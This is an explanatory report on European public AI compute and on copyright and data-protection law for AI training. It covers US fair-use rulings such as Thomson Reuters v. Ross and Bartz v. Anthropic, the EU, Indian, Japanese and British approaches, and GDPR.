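Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips by October 2025, according to Interface. The EuroHPC machines running or on the way in January 2026 had less than a third as many, and many of those chips were older and slower. EuroHPC JU also shares its machines among thousands of projects, including climate and physics simulations, while Colossus serves a single company.

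The seven gigafactories would change this comparison. Their minimum sizes add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents at first and 600,000 after expansion, but most would go to commercial customers. Private clusters will keep growing in the meantime.

### Who gets the benefit?

Supporters of public compute say it lets more people do AI research, and they can point to working models. Interface describes a model with 70 billion weights that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and TildeOpen, a model with more than 30 billion weights trained on LUMI and JUPITER. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani cite Spain's ALIA project, which used MareNostrum 5 to train open models in Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. A company selling worldwide has little commercial reason to give Basque much attention. These projects show that public supercomputers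 can produce useful models, though publishing a model isn't evidence that many people use it.

EuroHPC JU's own figures show strong demand. Between December 2021 and January 2026, it awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one computer within a supercomputer, often with several GPUs. But these figures cover every field of science, and they measure the time awarded, not the results.

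Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in places including Canada, the EU, India, Britain and the United States. They found that most programmes mainly serve researchers and have less to offer for wider public purposes. Interface's study of the first thirteen AI factories suggests the same. Eleven had a university or research institute as a partner, but only three offered to connect users with investors or other funders. Interface concluded that the sites suit research well and could help companies test ideas or adapt models, but can't expand on demand like commercial cloud services.

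This evidence is indirect because it concerns who runs the sites, not who uses them. Serving researchers is also a reasonable use of public money, since they publish their findings and train students whom companies later hire. The criticism does more to weaken the EU's claim that the AI factories will also boost business.

Davies and Vipra also warn that public compute could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. They see the clearest risk in subsidies like India's, which may simply add to the income of existing cloud companies. But publicly owned machines also need chips, and EuroHPC's operating supercomputers use chips from Nvidia and AMD. For the gigafactories, the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*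 that the chips are still American.

American companies may also become the gigafactories' biggest customers. In March the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium in which a large non-European cloud company held a dominant position. EuroHPC JU granted part of this request. Europeans must control the company that leads each consortium, and staff working in the EU must run the site's core systems. But a foreign cloud company can reserve a large block of capacity and use it to sell services, and the rules on European control may not apply to those services. The site must still screen the final users.

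Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to fill such large sites probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. EuroHPC JU seems to expect this, because it asks bidders to explain how they will add European customers over time. If those customers don't come, public money will have helped finance European data centres for Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

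Public compute can still make Europe less vulnerable. A foreign cloud company can cut off its customers within hours, much as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June. Chips already in a European building keep working even if new US export rules stop further deliveries. That protection lasts only until the chips become outdated, perhaps five years later. Bidders therefore have to plan for European-controlled software within four years of a site's opening, but EuroHPC JU only encourages them to use European chips.

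Davies and Vipra recommend considering conditions on the use of public compute, keeping industry lobbyists away from the strategy and dealing with market concentration directly. They don't conclude that governments should stop buying compute. The EU's planned competition for free gigafactory time includes such a condition, requiring winners to make their models widely available. Cominassi and Bani warn that without such terms, taxpayers can pay for a model that remains closed to them.

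### Cancelling a programme

Governments can cancel public compute projects fairly easily before they sign contracts. In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £500 million for AIRR and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, then promised £750 million for the Edinburgh machine less than a year later. The gigafactories will be harder to abandon once contracts are in force, because the public side must keep its commitment for at least five years and extend it if the operator substantially upgrades the equipment. Their expansion is much less certain. A consortium could open with 25,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 and then find the next EU budget has no money to help it reach 75,000.

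## US courts on training with copyrighted work

No US statute specifies whether a developer may train a model on somebody else's book, article or photograph. Judges are deciding this by applying fair use, a defence to copyright infringement that American courts developed from 1841 and Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976. Authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of lawsuits over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). On September 29, 2026, one of these cases led to the first US appeals court ruling on the subject.

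### How fair use works

Training starts with copying. A developer downloads a text, stores it and usually makes more copies while preparing it for the model. Making those copies without permission infringes copyright unless a defence applies. To decide whether the copying was fair, a court weighs four factors:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A commercial purpose counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, which adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original, counts in the copier's favour.
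2. **The nature of the work.** Novels and songs get more protection than factual works, and unpublished works get more than published ones.
3. **The amount taken.** Courts look at how much of the work the defendant copied, and whether the purpose required that much.
4. **The effect on the market.** This covers lost sales of the original and harm to markets that the owner could plausibly enter later.

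The statute doesn't say how much weight to give each factor, so careful judges can reach different results on the same facts. The copier has to prove the defence. In practice the first and fourth factors usually decide the case, and they overlap, because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation on the first factor. The foundation had licensed a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, based on another person's photograph, to a magazine. Warhol had changed the look of the photograph, but both images illustrated magazine stories about Prince.

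### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that lawyers use to find court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each one. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware.

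Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. For example, if a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts late rent may lose the right to evict the tenant for it, a LegalEase writer could turn this into a question, attach four to six passages from opinions, and label them great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The search engine learned from thousands of these examples which passages answer which questions, but it never showed the headnotes to its users.

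Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service a year later, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the Delaware trial court, at first left fair use to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and rejected the defence himself. He found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny it.

The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands, agreed with him. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court first had to decide whether the headnotes could be copyrighted. Under the Supreme Court's 1991 telephone-directory decision, a work needs only a small amount of creativity to qualify. The court found that Westlaw's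 editors met this test by choosing which points to summarise and which facts to include.

Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, everyone is free to use both the idea and its wording. The objection has some force for headnotes, since Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the language of the opinion. But the 2,243 headnotes in the case differed considerably from the opinions they summarised, and the court left open whether a headnote copied word for word from an opinion would qualify for copyright.

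The reasoning on fair use went as follows, in the account given by Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

Ross argued that its purpose differed from Westlaw's because Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas Ross used them only in training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross also relied on cases in which courts had allowed companies to copy software to make compatible products, but those companies had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying", since Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions and used headnotes because they were quicker.

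**Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which favoured Ross slightly.

**Amount.** Ross said it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (The 2,243 in the ruling are about 0.008 per cent, so Ross was presumably counting others in dispute.) The court replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. It was stricter on this factor than Judge Bibas, who had decided it for Ross, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains.

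Ross was building a market substitute for Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

### Does a licensing market rule out fair use?

Some reports drew a much broader rule from the decision. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, writes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. If that were right, nearly every AI developer would struggle to claim fair use, because many publishers now sell permission to train on their work.

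To support his view, Mills quotes the court as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on the headnotes. But this finding bears on only one of the four fair use factors. Montgomery-Reeves summarises the holding without mentioning licences, and gives two reasons for the result: Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw, and it used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. A developer whose product does something quite different could win the case even if it lost the argument about licensing.

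The opinion also states that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", meaning that it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says the court "went out of its way" to say so, though copyright lawyers expect to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sides with rights holders on whether the reasoning applies to those cases.

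He is probably right about some defendants. The court asked what the finished product was for, which can be asked of any AI company. A music generator trained on songs makes songs, and a news chatbot trained on articles may answer questions that people used to look up in a newspaper. Both are a lot like Ross's product. There is less resemblance in a general chatbot that learned English partly from novels and now mostly writes computer code. Its developer can also make a better case for necessity than Ross could, since no free collection of modern prose is comparable to ten million court opinions.

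### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal trial judges in San Francisco had already ruled on generative AI, within two days of each other in June 2025. Both cases concerned language models trained on books, and both developers had downloaded many of those books from pirate libraries.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered how Anthropic acquired the books separately from how it trained on them. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup found that training on the books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, because the scan replaced the paper copy. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not, even if Anthropic might later use some of them for training. The authors who sued had not claimed that Anthropic's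 models gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not decide whether that would infringe.

The authors also argued that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed with the comparison between training a model and teaching pupils to write. A teacher trains a few dozen pupils, who need years to write anything, whereas one model can help millions of people produce books at almost no cost. Chhabria called the resulting harm market dilution. In an invented example, 1,000 romance novels share a million sales, an average of 1,000 each. If AI-written novels then take a fifth of those sales, the average for the original books drops to 800, even though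 no AI novel contains a sentence from any of them. He thought such harm would often make unlicensed training unlawful.

Meta won anyway, because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful in general.

Proving dilution may be difficult even for better-prepared authors. A 100,000-word romance novel comes to about 130,000 tokens, roughly a millionth of one per cent of a 10-trillion-token training set. A model trained without it would write romance just as well. Removing half a million such books might make a noticeable difference, although they would still be less than one per cent of the tokens. An author who sues alone therefore has a weak claim about causation, while a large class of authors has a stronger one. Courts also haven't settled whether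 dilution counts as harm at all, because they have usually counted lost sales only when the competing product uses the plaintiff's own expression.

| | *Ross* | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Third Circuit | Trial court in San Francisco | Trial court in San Francisco |
| What the system does | Finds passages in court opinions | Writes text | Writes text |
| Was the training fair? | No | Yes | Yes, on the evidence offered |
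| Competition from the product | Counted, because Ross was replacing Westlaw | Did not count | Could count, but the authors lacked evidence |
| Lost fees for permission to train | Counted, according to Mills | Did not count | Did not count |

The outcomes are compatible because Ross copied a competitor's work to build a competing product, and the two chatbot developers did not. The judges' views of market harm are harder to reconcile.

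### What Anthropic paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. US law lets a court award between 750 and 30,000 dollars for each infringed work without proof of actual loss, and up to 150,000 dollars if the infringement was wilful. Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a class that eventually covered 482,460 works. The range at trial was therefore roughly

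482,460 × 750 dollars ≈ 362 million dollars

to

482,460 × 150,000 dollars ≈ 72 billion dollars

Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills. Divided equally, the money comes to

1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ 3,109 dollars per work

before lawyers' fees. For most trade books the default is to split this evenly between author and publisher, which leaves each with about 1,550 dollars. The payment is about four times the ordinary statutory minimum and two per cent of the maximum.

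The list of works is much shorter than the list of pirated copies because it leaves out duplicates and books their owners had not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners of the excluded books received nothing, but they gave up no claims.

Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. In return, owners of the listed books gave up their claims over past downloading, storage and training. The settlement does not license future training, and authors can still sue over the models' outputs. It did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain the models, so whatever they had learned from the books stayed in their weights.

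Mills reports that other plaintiffs are already citing the figure of about $3,100 as a benchmark for damages. It is a reasonable benchmark for piracy, but it is little guide to the value of permission to train. Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, and Anthropic could have avoided most of the liability by buying a copy of each book, which at $20 a copy would have cost less than $10 million for the whole list. A developer that buys and scans its books would avoid this claim, though it could still face others in other courts.

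### The circularity argument

Suppose a product takes no sales from the original work, and the owner's only complaint is that the developer should have paid to train on it. The total harm to the owner can be written as

H = S + pL

where S is the value of lost sales, L is the fee the owner would have charged for training, and p is 1 if the law requires permission and 0 if it does not. A developer that needs no permission owes no fee, so the owner has lost nothing by not receiving one. When S is zero, a judge who counts L as harm has already assumed that p is 1. But whether the developer needed permission is exactly what the judge is supposed to decide. On this reasoning every fair use causes harm, since an owner could always have asked for money, and the fourth factor would favour owners in every case.

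This objection could be made to Judge Bibas's 2025 opinion. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) quotes his statement that an effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that he also expected Ross to show that no such market could exist. Ross told the appeals court that there was no such market, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. But it is nearly impossible to prove that a market will never develop. On the other side, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and the Writers Guild of America West argued that unlicensed training undermines an established market.

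The Second Circuit in New York answered the circularity argument in 1994, when it ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had been photocopying articles from research journals. The court acknowledged the danger of circularity and said it would count lost fees only in "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Texaco could easily have paid, because publishers had set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. Fair use exists partly for situations where getting permission is impractical, and that reason no longer applies once an owner sells permission at a known price.

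The reply works less well for AI, because the lawsuits helped create the market. A developer that would probably win in court may still pay a publisher to avoid years of litigation, and the next publisher can cite that deal as evidence that a market exists. The contracts often also include extras such as new articles or access to an archive, so their prices don't measure the value of the right to train alone.

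Judges Alsup and Chhabria avoided the circularity by first deciding whether the use was transformative. Under their approach, lost licensing fees can count only if it wasn't. This is logically sound, but it makes the fourth factor depend heavily on the first, and judges often disagree about what counts as transformative.

Thomson Reuters's claim to lost fees was odd, since it had refused to sell Ross a copyright licence. It had instead lost the advantage of keeping its headnotes away from a rival, which copyright normally allows an owner to do. The court also had good evidence of lost sales, so it could have ignored the lost fees and still decided the fourth factor for Thomson Reuters. The circularity argument is therefore a poor reason to think that *Ross* was wrongly decided, though it is a good reason not to apply the passage about licensing to a product that doesn't compete with anything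 the owner sells.

### Who has to follow these rulings

The *Ross* decision binds federal trial courts within the Third Circuit, and later panels of the same appeals court must normally follow it. Courts elsewhere may find it persuasive but need not follow it. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* bind nobody outside the two cases, including other judges on the same court. An appeal from either would have gone to the Ninth Circuit, so Mills is wrong to suggest that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*.

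The Third Circuit is disproportionately important because it includes Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated and can therefore be sued. A publisher that wants to rely on *Ross* may file there, although the developer can ask a judge to move the case to California.

Ross asked all the court's active judges to rehear the appeal, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The judges refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Court accepts only about one petition in a hundred, often waits until appeals courts disagree, and might prefer a case about a chatbot. The New York Times and a group of authors including George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and their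 cases could eventually produce a ruling from the Second Circuit. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on October 19, 2026. They say it got around technical barriers on their websites, a claim that doesn't depend only on whether training is fair.

Once the Supreme Court rules, its decision could last a long time. In 1984 it held by five votes to four that people could record television programmes at home to watch later, and that decision is still law even though the video recorder is obsolete. Judges follow earlier rulings partly so that people can plan around them, and those plans then become a reason to keep the rulings. If AI companies had spent ten years buying and scanning books, or paying publishers, because of a ruling, they would cite that investment as a reason to keep it.

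Congress can change the rule whenever it can agree on a new one, because fair use is set by statute and the Constitution does not fix its terms. In 1987 an appeals court stopped a biographer from quoting J.D. Salinger's unpublished letters, and publishers feared that nobody could safely quote unpublished material. Congress responded in 1992 by adding a sentence to the statute saying that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use.

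A dispute over player pianos is closer to the present one. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls that operated them were not copies of the music, so the makers owed composers nothing. Congress overrode the decision in 1909 by creating a compulsory licence. Once a composer had allowed someone to make a mechanical recording of a song, anyone else could make one for a fee of two cents a copy. Congress chose this over a simple right to refuse because it was worried that one large manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers. A similar scheme for AI would pay authors and keep the largest developers from buying exclusive rights to the best material. But composers wanted a higher rate and record companies did not, and the fee stayed at two cents for almost seventy years, until 1978, by which time inflation had removed most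 of its value.

The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Congress may not order courts to reopen final judgments, so the authors in *Bartz* would keep their money even if Congress passed a new statute. A Supreme Court win for Ross would not bring back the search engine it shut down in 2021.

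## Training-data laws in the EU, India, Britain and Japan

American judges are deciding how a 1976 copyright statute applies to AI training. The EU and Japan passed laws on automated copying shortly before language models came into wide use. An Indian government committee has proposed a payment scheme, and Britain has proposed and dropped two reforms since 2022.

Suppose a publisher sells a living author's novel as an ebook in all four places, and a company that has bought a copy wants to train a commercial chatbot on it. A legislature can require the company to get permission first (opt-in), allow the use unless the copyright owner has objected (opt-out), allow it for a fee set by law (a compulsory licence), or allow it free of charge (a broad exception).

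These options differ in who has to do the work. If a developer wants a million books from a million owners, and finding and negotiating with each owner costs 100 euros, opt-in costs 100 million euros before any author is paid. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, calls this the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people hold a veto that nobody can use the resource. The brief, based on research paid for by Meta, favours an opt-out. But an opt-out shifts much of the work to authors, who have to learn that they can object and then follow the correct procedure. A compulsory licence spares both sides the negotiations, though somebody has to set the price and divide the money.

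### The EU: allowed unless the owner objects

The EU's copyright directive of 2019 has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone mine a work for any purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not expressly reserved the right. For works published online, software must be able to read the reservation.

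The company may therefore train on the novel without permission, and owes nothing beyond the price of the ebook, unless the publisher has opted out. Opting out does not remove the novel from models already trained on it.

Authors' groups have argued that legislators in 2019 were not thinking of generative AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 weakened this argument by referring directly to Article 4. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary asks for the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not for individual works. The novelist might learn that a developer scraped a certain ebook site without learning whether it copied her book. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

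In November 2025 a regional court in Munich limited the Article 4 exception. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT produced largely intact in response to simple requests. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the versions stored in the weights were legally copies. Article 4 covers copies made to analyse a work, and the court decided that a lasting copy inside the model goes beyond analysis. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the outputs. The ruling was open to appeal.

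By this reasoning, if a model can recite long passages of a novel, its developer could be infringing the copyright even if the owner never opted out. A model is more likely to be able to recite a famous book that thousands of websites quote than an obscure one.

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs ad-funded Hungarian news sites. As its example of infringement, it cited an answer in which Google's chatbot, Gemini, summarised an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary gave the length, width and depth of a pool that the article never mentioned, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

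Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave his view on November 3. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treated the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional.

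In Szpunar's view, Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, within two limits that Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. First, a developer may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. Second, it must respect opt-outs, and even a sentence in a website's terms of use could count as one if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Szpunar also concluded that the "three-step test" did not require a narrower reading of Article 4. This international rule limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner.

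He was stricter about chatbots that fetch articles to answer a question. They may repeat the facts, but they infringe if they bypass a paywall or follow the wording so closely that nobody needs the original. Rijo reports that Like Company's own example probably does not meet that test.

The opinion does not reject the Munich court's concern about memorisation. According to Courthouse News, Google's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that no one can completely rule out statistical systems reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence of it in this case. The court has not set a date for its judgment.

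### Pressure to change the EU rule

The European Parliament voted in March for a lasting solution to the dispute over AI and copyright (Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026), but only the Commission can propose a law. The Commission consulted copyright holders, AI developers and others until November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks later, Germany and ten other member states called for new rules (Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026).

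Even supporters of an opt-out criticise the EU's version. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the widely used free copyright licences, says in its submission *Key Issues* (2026) that there is no agreed standard and that developers don't respect the existing tools. It proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. Technology companies fear that the Commission will require methods that don't work. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), written for an industry-backed policy site, warns that such a requirement would make AI development significantly harder and more expensive.

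In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the Society, a group of academics, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals rent out AI systems, while creators still lack control and a fair share of the revenue. The fear seems reasonable, because the largest developers can most easily afford to pay many publishers.

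Biga makes a different case for leaving the law alone. European developers have already invested on the basis of the 2019 directive, and a change would make those investments less valuable. A change would also take years, because the EU would have to legislate and every member state would then have to amend its national law. Lock-in usually begins this way, and the argument will get stronger each year that developers build on the exception, whether or not it is a good one.

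### India: a compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee led by India's industry department, which is responsible for copyright, proposed a mandatory blanket licence. A developer could train on any work it had lawfully accessed, and the owner could not refuse. The developer would pay royalties once it started earning money from the model.

A government-appointed body would set the royalty as a percentage of the developer's global revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works. A single non-profit organisation, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money and distribute it through copyright societies and similar groups for each type of work. Developers that already earn money from models trained on copyrighted works would owe royalties for past use too.

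If the royalty rate is r, the developer's revenue is V, and N works share the money equally, each work earns

r × V ÷ N

The committee did not set a rate. If the rate were 1 per cent and a developer with revenue of 10 billion dollars had used 50 million works, the pool would be 100 million dollars, and an equal split would give the novel two dollars a year from that developer. A different split could give a bestseller far more, but the collective would have trouble finding a fair one, since nobody can easily measure how much a single novel contributed to a model. Sales figures are easy to count, but using them would favour books that already earn well.

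The revenue base is also controversial. An Indian royalty on worldwide revenue would cover income from customers in Brazil and Canada. If twenty countries each charged 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, a developer would owe 20 per cent of its revenue, whatever its profit. A royalty on Indian revenue alone would avoid this but would raise much less money. A percentage has the advantage of keeping up with inflation, unlike the two-cent fee that the US Congress set for song recordings in 1909.

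Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, sat on the committee and dissented, preferring an exception with an opt-out. Many rights holders also dislike the plan, because they would lose the power to refuse the use of their work. A newspaper with a valuable archive could probably negotiate a better price alone than it would get from a shared pool.

The Delhi High Court complicated the proposal on July 24, 2026, when it refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright. Justice Amit Bansal found provisionally that OpenAI's training fell within fair dealing, a defence that covers only the purposes listed in India's Copyright Act. He reasoned that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if training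 required licences from multiple sources (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). He also gave weight to India's own developers and to ChatGPT's millions of Indian users, many of whom pay nothing.

The committee's plan would avoid the problem that worried the judge, because a developer would deal with one collective. But if training is already lawful without payment, developers have little reason to accept a royalty, and Parliament would be adding a new charge instead of clarifying existing law. The order is provisional and concerns the facts of ANI's case. An opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), advises developers not to read it as permission to ignore copyright.

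The royalty scheme would need an amendment to the Copyright Act. The committee promised a second working paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

### Japan: a broad exception

Japan amended its Copyright Act in 2018, and Article 30-4 took effect in January 2019. It lets anyone use a work, for profit or otherwise, as far as necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a novel counts as enjoyment in this sense, but extracting statistical patterns from it and millions of other texts does not. AI developers therefore don't have to ask or pay to use the novel this way, and the statute gives publishers no general right to opt out.

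Under March 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the copyright exception does not apply if even one of a developer's purposes is enjoyment of the work. A developer needs permission to fine-tune a model on a novelist's books so that users can get recognisable passages from them. Imitating only the novelist's style does not infringe copyright, which protects expression but not style.

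Article 30-4 also excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The agency's guidance, which doesn't bind the courts, gives as its main example copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A publisher that sells its novels as a training dataset could therefore have a claim against a developer that copies the dataset without paying. The agency adds that blocking crawlers can be evidence that a publisher plans to sell such a dataset. This gives large publishers something close to an opt-out, but it does little for an author with one book and no dataset to sell.

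Japanese rights holders have become less willing to accept the exception as models have improved. In October 2025 the Content Overseas Distribution Association, whose members include the animation company Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train the video generator Sora 2. The association argued that copying during training may infringe copyright when the outputs closely resemble particular works. Developers have a strong interest in keeping the current law, which lets them train models for profit without paying rights holders.

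### Britain: two abandoned plans

British copyright law has a text and data mining exception only for non-commercial research. In 2022 the government proposed extending it to any purpose, with no opt-out, but dropped the plan the following year after protests from the creative industries. In December 2024 a new government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out for rights holders, like the EU's. More than a thousand musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest. Of those who responded through the government's online survey, 88 per cent wanted to require licences in all cases and 3 per cent supported the government's plan. Creative organisations had encouraged their members to respond, so the figures reflect that campaign more than public opinion.

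The House of Lords then tried several times to amend an unrelated data bill to require disclosure of training data. The government resisted, but as a compromise it accepted a duty to publish a report and an economic assessment. It published the report on March 18, 2026, and said the same day that an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but it did not choose a replacement. In a letter of October 13, *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons culture committee told the minister for creative industries that it was unclear which department was in charge of the subject. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas of performers, planned for the summer, and about support for collective licensing.

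At the Labour Party conference in September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain's position on copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" with the usual architecture. He offered this as a reason not to pass a law against superintelligence. In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer at the firm CMS said the minister was overstating how strict the law is. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. If it trains on other material, it risks a civil lawsuit, but probably not a criminal charge.

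So Narayan described an expense as a ban. Copyright law is also a poor safety rule, because any developer that can afford licences could train whatever model it liked.

British law also does not keep out models trained elsewhere. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. The evidence differed from that in the Munich case, where the ruling looks like the reverse. OpenAI's models had produced the songs' lyrics, while Getty had dropped its claims about outputs during the case.

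The novel gets these answers under the four laws. India has two rows because the proposal would replace the present position.

| Law | May the company train on the novel? | Must anyone ask or object? | Who receives money for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | The owner must object; after that, the company must ask | Nobody, unless the owner opts out and sells permission |
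| India, current law | Probably, on the Delhi court's provisional view | No | Nobody |
| India, proposed law | Yes | No, and the owner cannot refuse | Authors and publishers, through one collective |
| Japan | Yes, within limits | Usually no | Usually nobody |
| Britain | Only with permission, if the training happens there | The company must ask | Whoever owns the rights, by contract |

### Training on personal data

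The novel may also contain information about people who hold no copyright in it. If the author thanks her oncologist by name, the book contains personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines broadly as information about an identifiable person. A copyright licence from the publisher doesn't cover the oncologist's rights under the GDPR.

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is one, but AI developers mostly rely on another, "legitimate interests". In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to apply this ground to AI models. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it has to consider whether less would do. The rights of the people concerned must not outweigh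 the developer's interest. The board pointed to factors such as whether the data was public and whether people could reasonably expect this use. A developer could probably justify using an oncologist's name from a published book without much difficulty, but would find it harder to justify using someone's private messages.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, accepted this ground in a case against Meta. A consumer organisation had asked the court to stop Meta from training its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, who could object through a form. The court refused after a preliminary examination, and Meta began training a few days later. EU law therefore allows at least some training on personal data without consent, in effect through another opt-out.

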